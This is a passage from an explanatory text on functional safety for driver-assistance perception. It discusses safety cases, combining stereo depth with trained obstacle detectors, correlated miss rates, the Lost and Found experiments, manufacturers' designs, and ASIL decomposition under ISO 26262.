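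Critics reply that the same structure can make weak evidence look stronger than it is. A figure such as 2.20 × 10⁻⁷ looks precise, but most of it comes from 67 images. The people who write a safety case also want to reach a particular conclusion. After an RAF Nimrod aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people, Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger. The people who prepared the safety case had assumed from the start that the Nimrod was safe. Learned perception adds to the difficulty because, as Borg and colleagues report, there is still no agreed way to decide when the evidence about a particular weakness is sufficient.

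SMIRK supports both positions. The SMIRK paper concludes that the system met every requirement, although it missed the construction worker too often and one limit had changed from 1% to 3%. Readers can see both facts only because the paper includes the requirements and the results for each group, not just a score of 94.4%.

That openness is unusual, because a manufacturer normally shows its safety case only to the approval authority. The benefit therefore depends on how closely the assessors look. Countries that apply a UN Regulation also accept each other's approvals, so a superficial audit in one country can give the manufacturer access to many other markets. Assessors can guard against this by asking for the raw results, choosing for themselves which groups to examine, and running physical tests on the groups with the weakest results. For SMIRK, that would have meant a few dozen more runs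 with the construction worker.

Monitoring after release can also test a safety case if the case makes numerical predictions. It cannot test a claim that the development process was "appropriate". A manufacturer that predicts one false activation per 2 million kilometres should see about 50 in the first 100 million. If its cars record 400, some part of the safety case was wrong, even if the auditor found it convincing.

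## Using stereo distance to check a learned detector

A manufacturer that does not fully trust a trained detector can give the car a second way to find obstacles. In one such design, the car processes the camera images through two separate channels. One uses stereo distance to detect that something is standing in the road, and the other uses the trained network to identify it. If the network has learned to treat deer as background, a deer in the lane still appears in the distance measurements. The benefit depends on how the car responds when the channels disagree, and on how often both miss the same obstacle.

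### The four combinations

Manufacturers choose their own responses. The table gives one reasonable set.

| Stereo | Network | Likely explanation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacle | Object | A real car, pedestrian or cyclist | Brake, using the class to predict how the object will move |
| Obstacle | Nothing | An unfamiliar object, or a stereo error | Slow down gently, then brake hard if the measurement persists |
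| Nothing | Object | An object that stereo can't measure, or a picture of one | Find out whether stereo measured empty road or measured nothing |
| Nothing | Nothing | An empty road, or an obstacle that both have missed | Drive on, unless the images are too poor to trust |

When only stereo reports an obstacle, the car usually has some time to check. A car travelling at 50 km/h that can brake at 9 m/s² needs 11 metres to stop. If stereo first reports the obstacle 40 metres away, the software has about two seconds before the car must brake, or 40 frames at 20 frames a second. A stationary object should approach at the car's speed. If the software matches each bar of the railing described earlier with a neighbouring bar, the railing would seem to approach at 39 or 70 km/h. Such a difference is a useful warning sign but doesn't prove an error, since a slow vehicle ahead could also approach at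 39 km/h.

When only the network reports an object, the software needs to distinguish between stereo measuring empty road and stereo having no measurement. If stereo has measured flat road where the network reports a pedestrian, the network may have detected a painting on the tarmac. If stereo has no measurement because the surface is too plain to match between the two images, the gap isn't evidence against the detection. Software that treated the gap as empty road could cancel a correct detection of a white lorry.

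The last combination, in which both stereo and the detector miss an object, is the most dangerous because the car can't distinguish it from an empty road. The car can respond only to indirect signs, such as a large area of saturated pixels, by slowing down or asking the driver to take over.

### Braking on either report or on both

The simplest rule is to brake when either channel reports an obstacle. The car then fails to brake only if both channels miss the obstacle, but it also brakes for every false report from either one. If the car instead brakes only when both channels report an obstacle, a false report from one channel has no effect, but a miss by either one prevents braking.

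Suppose the channels miss fractions p₁ and p₂ of all obstacles. The probability that both miss the same one is:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two channels' misses. It is 0 if the channels miss obstacles independently and 1 if they always miss the same ones. The formula is a rearranged definition of correlation. The table shows the results for two channels that each miss 1% of obstacles.

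| Rule | Obstacles missed if ρ = 0 | Obstacles missed if ρ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Brake on either report | 0.01% | 0.11% |
| Brake only on both | 1.99% | 1.89% |

A correlation of 0.1 makes joint misses eleven times as common as they would be if the two systems missed obstacles independently. The network misses 11% of the obstacles that stereo has missed, compared with 1% of all obstacles.

A single shared difficulty can cause such a correlation. Suppose 1% of obstacles appear in blinding low sun, each channel misses a third of those, and the channels otherwise fail independently. If each channel misses 1% of all obstacles, both miss the same obstacle in 0.12% of cases, and 96% of those joint misses happen in low sun.

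Testing the channels separately can't reveal this. About 300 encounters without a miss are enough to show that a channel misses less than 1%, but two such results can't be multiplied to claim a joint miss rate of 0.01%. Testing both channels together over 300 encounters isn't enough either, because a pair with a joint miss rate of 0.11% has a 72% chance of completing them without a joint miss. By the 3/N rule, showing a joint rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 encounters without a joint miss.

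Whether a car should brake when either sensor detects an obstacle, or only when both do, depends on who is supervising. SMIRK, the simulated braking system described earlier, relies on a driver to catch misses, so it brakes only when its radar and camera agree. A driverless car has more reason to brake when either one detects an obstacle, so it needs other ways to limit false activations.

### Shared causes and other sensors

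Stereo matching and the network use the same cameras, so anything that spoils the images, such as darkness, glare or a dirty windscreen, can hamper both at the same time. Neither channel can detect a pedestrian hidden behind a van. The two channels may also share a power supply and a processor.

Radar removes several of these causes. It emits its own signal, so it works in darkness, and it is much less sensitive to fog than a camera. It also measures closing speed directly. But its resolution is coarse, and small objects made of wood or plastic may reflect little of the signal. The IIHS clothing tests also suggest that a second sensor helps only if the software acts on its readings.

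Lidar also works in the dark and measures an object's shape in much finer detail than radar does, but in bad weather it may miss the same objects the cameras miss.

A third channel also lets the car brake when any two of the three agree. If each channel independently misses 1% of obstacles, at least two miss the same obstacle only 0.03% of the time, and a false report from one channel still doesn't cause braking. With two channels, the designer has to choose between missing fewer obstacles and preventing a single false report from causing braking.

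### The Lost and Found experiments

The best-known early test of the two-channel idea used Lost and Found, a dataset of small obstacles that Pinggera and colleagues recorded with a stereo camera. Such obstacles are dangerous; the researchers cite about 150 deaths from lost cargo on American roads in 2011. The dataset has 112 video sequences and 2,104 labelled frames. The training and test sequences were recorded in different places, and 9 of the 35 objects in the test sequences do not appear in the training set.

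*Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues, 2016) combined that group's stereo method, described earlier, with a trained network. The network labels every pixel as free road, unexpected obstacle or background. It learned from the Lost and Found dataset and the city scenes of Cityscapes, and it relied heavily on context, since a lost object usually has road around it.

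| Rule | Obstacles detected | Frames with a false detection |
|---|---|---|
| Stereo alone | 55.4% | 28.0% |
| Network alone | 73.8% | 5.3% |
| Both must report | 42.1% | 0.3% |
| Either may report | 84.1% | 30.4% |
| Weighted combination | 82.8% | 24.4% |

Stereo missed 44.6% of the obstacles and the network missed 26.2%. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same obstacle 11.7% of the time. The actual figure was 15.9%, which gives a correlation of about 0.19 between their misses. Small, distant objects were probably hard for both.

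Both channels produced a false detection in the same place in only 0.3% of frames, so agreement between them was strong evidence of a real obstacle.

Individual scenes show why the channels complemented each other. In one, stereo, but not the network, detected a shadow as an obstacle, partly because the cameras had drifted slightly out of alignment. In another, only the network detected two objects 5 cm high at 42 metres. In a third, stereo cleanly detected a small child on a toy car, but the network detected the child only partly, because it had been trained to classify pedestrians and vehicles as background.

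Ramos and colleagues emphasise that combining stereo with a learned detector found about 50% more obstacles than stereo alone, with 13% fewer false detections per frame. A manufacturer that already has a trained network would instead compare the combination with the network alone. Adding stereo through the weighted combination raised detection from 73.8% to 82.8%, but also raised the share of frames with a false detection from 5.3% to 24.4%.

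The weighted combination converts each channel's evidence into a probability that an obstacle exists, adds a third probability from the disparity map, and combines them using Bayes' rule. The result also depends on how common the researchers assume obstacles to be. Suppose the network gives 0.9, stereo has no detection and so counts as a neutral 0.5, and the disparity map gives 0.6. If the assumed probability of an obstacle is 0.5, the combined probability is 0.93, above the researchers' threshold of 0.7. If it is 0.01, the result is 0.12 and the software ignores the object. The researchers chose 0.5 to favour detection, although the dataset suggested a value below 0.01. A safety assessor would need to examine that choice as closely as the detector.

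None of these rates applies directly to a production car. The dataset deliberately includes difficult roads, which increases false detections, and the scoring counts an object as found if a single narrow strip matches it, which inflates the detection rate. In ordinary driving, the combined system produced one false detection every 2 km. Tracking objects over time and ignoring those outside the car's path would remove many of these, but the acceptable rate in the earlier example was one false activation per 2 million km.

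### Results from 2025 and 2026

Trained networks have since become much better at finding objects outside their known categories, even from a single image. Researchers often set the threshold so that the network finds 95% of the obstacle pixels, then measure what percentage of harmless pixels it wrongly flags. On one version of Lost and Found, *OoDDINO* (2025) lists a rate of 10.36% for a method from 2017 and 2.52% for one from 2023, though some methods published in between did far worse. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports 2.89% on a different, more varied set of anomalies.

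These rates are per pixel, so they can't be compared directly with the 2016 figures, which are for objects. Even a low rate can cover a large area. If the road fills a quarter of a Lost and Found image, 2.52% of the road is about 13,000 pixels, more than the back of a car covers at 50 metres. *Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (2026) notes that the standard scoring ignores everything beyond the road and pavement, so it does not count false alarms among trees and buildings.

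Distance estimates can help even without a second camera. *Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (2026) combines a network's confidence with distance estimated from one image, and reports strong results on Lost and Found. But a trained network produces that estimate, so it is not an independent measurement like triangulation.

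In *Depth and Image Fusion for Road Obstacle Detection Using Stereo Camera*, Perezyabov, Gavrilenkov and Afanasyev (2025) show how stereo can complement an image method that needs no training. They monitored an underground car park with fixed cameras. The image method separated regions by colour and could find small boxes, but it struggled when a box was the same colour as the floor. Stereo found larger objects regardless of colour, but its distance measurements fluctuated on plain and mirror-like surfaces. The system accepted detections from either method and worked only to 10 or 15 metres, so the results provide little evidence about braking at speed.

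*DDStereo* (Mu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest recent match to the design in this section, a system built for fast obstacle detection. One branch uses disparity to estimate the probability that an object is present, and another uses the left image to estimate the probability of each known class. The anomaly score is the presence probability minus the highest class probability. For example, an object with a presence probability of 0.9 and a highest class probability of 0.1 scores 0.8, so the software treats it as a real but unfamiliar obstacle. If the same object were classed as "car" with a probability of 0.85, it would score only 0.05.

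The researchers tested DDStereo on edited driving images containing 58 categories that were missing from its training data, such as a rhinoceros and a bench. It achieved an average precision of 78% for locating these objects in three dimensions, though a predicted box needed only a 25% overlap with the true one to count as correct. It processed each image pair in 24 milliseconds, fast enough for use in a car.

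But both branches are trained, and the result depended on the training data. When the researchers used only a tenth of the extra training images, the average precision for unfamiliar objects fell from 78% to 55%. The branches also share part of the network, including the internal slots that hold candidate objects. Giving each branch its own slots reduced the score to 51%, mainly because the software could no longer reliably pair their results. Sharing improved accuracy here, but it also gives the branches more ways to fail together, which weakens a safety argument.

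Mu and colleagues also tried the system on Lost and Found without retraining it. It found several unfamiliar obstacles but missed a white one and wrongly flagged a roadside bin. They published example images from this test but no detection rate. They acknowledge that the method is sensitive to changes in the camera's geometry.

### Production designs

Subaru is developing a system that joins stereo and trained perception more closely than the two-channel design does. Subaru (2024) announced that it would work with the chip maker AMD on a chip that both processes stereo images and runs a trained network. At a 2026 exhibition, the companies described applying the AI to the cloud of three-dimensional points that the stereo camera produces (JSAE, *Next-generation advanced driver assistance technology combining stereo camera recognition and AI*, 2026). This may well improve recognition, but if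 stereo puts a group of points in the wrong place, the network receives the same error, so the two would be poor checks on each other.

The system is not yet on sale. Subaru said in October 2026 that it would gradually introduce a control unit built around the AMD chip and that it planned to launch cars designed for software updates in the second half of the decade (Reuters, *Subaru targets software-defined vehicle launch for late 2020s*, 2026). Infineon will supply the unit's main controller for driver assistance, which will combine data from cameras, radar and other sensors (Evertiq, 2026).

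Subaru also showed test cars that month, and News On Japan's *Subaru Unveils Advanced Driver Assistance System* gives the late 2020s as the production target. Journalists rode in a car that drove hands-free at a set speed of up to 135 km/h and automatically determined when to overtake. Delorme (2026), in *Le prochain EyeSight décidera seul quand dépasser la voiture devant*, reports that this car was a current Levorg with its existing stereo camera and four corner radars. The demonstration therefore provides no evidence about the new chip.

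Astemo, formerly Hitachi Astemo, also combines the two methods. AMD (2023) announced that its chip would run both stereo and single-camera processing in an Astemo unit that detects objects across 120 degrees, three times the angle of the previous model. Two cameras seldom both cover all of such a wide view, so at the edges the car may have to rely on single-camera processing alone.

Another benefit, according to Astemo's exhibition sheet *3D sensing technology contributing to the evolution of autonomous driving*, is that feeding three-dimensional data to a trained model reduces the training data it needs and makes it easier to adapt to other vehicles. This is plausible, because the model no longer has to learn distance from appearance, but the sheet gives no measurements. It also labels the disparity calculation as AI, so this stereo channel could have training-related failures of its own.

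Bosch's third-generation multi-purpose camera runs separate image-processing paths in parallel, but it has only one lens. According to Bosch's *Features and functionality of the multi purpose camera generation 3*, one path recognises typical objects with programmed rules and another uses neural networks. A third calculates the shape of kerbs and barriers from how points move through the image as the car drives.

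That third path is geometric, but it is weakest directly ahead. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a point one metre to the side of the camera's line of travel shifts by only 0.4 pixels as the car moves from 50 to 49 metres away, and a point on that line does not shift at all. Stereo with a 350 mm baseline gives both points a disparity of 7 pixels at 50 metres, even when the car is standing still. Bosch's design is good evidence that manufacturers value running different methods side by side, but it does not provide the same check as stereo.

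None of the three companies gives a joint miss rate or a correlation in these descriptions. The published measurements come from research systems, and the statements about products describe only the designers' intentions.

### Splitting an integrity requirement

A manufacturer might argue that a stereo channel allows the trained network to meet a lower ASIL, since a mistake by the network alone would no longer be dangerous. ISO 26262 permits splitting a safety requirement between two elements in this way, as in the earlier example of unwanted motorway braking, and calls it ASIL decomposition. An ASIL D requirement can become two ASIL B requirements, one at C and one at A, or one at D with the other element under ordinary quality management.

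As in that example, each element must satisfy the original safety requirement by itself, and the two must be sufficiently independent. To show independence, the manufacturer has to look for failures that could affect both, including failures that spread from one to the other. Anything they share has to meet the original level.

The first condition requires the argument to name a specific hazard. To prevent unnecessary braking, each channel must be able to block a false request, so the car brakes only when both agree. To prevent missed obstacles, each channel must be able to start braking alone. A two-channel system can't follow both rules for the same braking action, so a manufacturer can't use one pair of channels to lower the network's ASIL for both hazards.

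In the 2016 results, stereo alone missed 44.6% of the small obstacles and produced a false detection in 28% of frames, so it could not have met either requirement on those roads. It would do much better with cars and lorries at close range, and a narrower requirement might be realistic.

Independence is also difficult because both channels use the same cameras behind the same windscreen, so those parts keep the original ASIL. Subaru's design has a further dependency if the network takes stereo points as its input. Subaru (2025) reports that an outside body has certified the chip's circuit designs for both stereo recognition and AI inference to ASIL C. This certificate concerns how the circuits handle faults, not how often the trained network recognises a pedestrian.

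Even a valid ASIL split would not permit the network to miss more people, because an ASIL does not cover functional insufficiencies. To assess those, the manufacturer needs the joint miss rate, which is the share of obstacles that both the network and stereo miss. Suppose the target is 0.01%. If the network misses 1% of obstacles and its misses are independent of stereo's, stereo could also miss 1%. But if the network misses 11% of the obstacles that stereo misses, stereo may miss no more than 0.09%.

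The claim is most convincing for a limited task, such as detecting any obstacle within 10 metres, which Salay and Czarnecki propose assigning to conventional software. A car that brakes at 9 m/s² can stop in that distance from 48 km/h, ignoring the delay before the brakes take hold. Rule-based stereo suits this task because its distance errors are small at close range and its matching failures have causes that engineers can test. In the 2016 experiment, it detected more than 90% of objects at least 20 pixels tall, or roughly 20 cm at 20 metres. It could still have missed almost one in ten, so the manufacturer would need much stronger results before relying on stereo alone, even within 10 metres.
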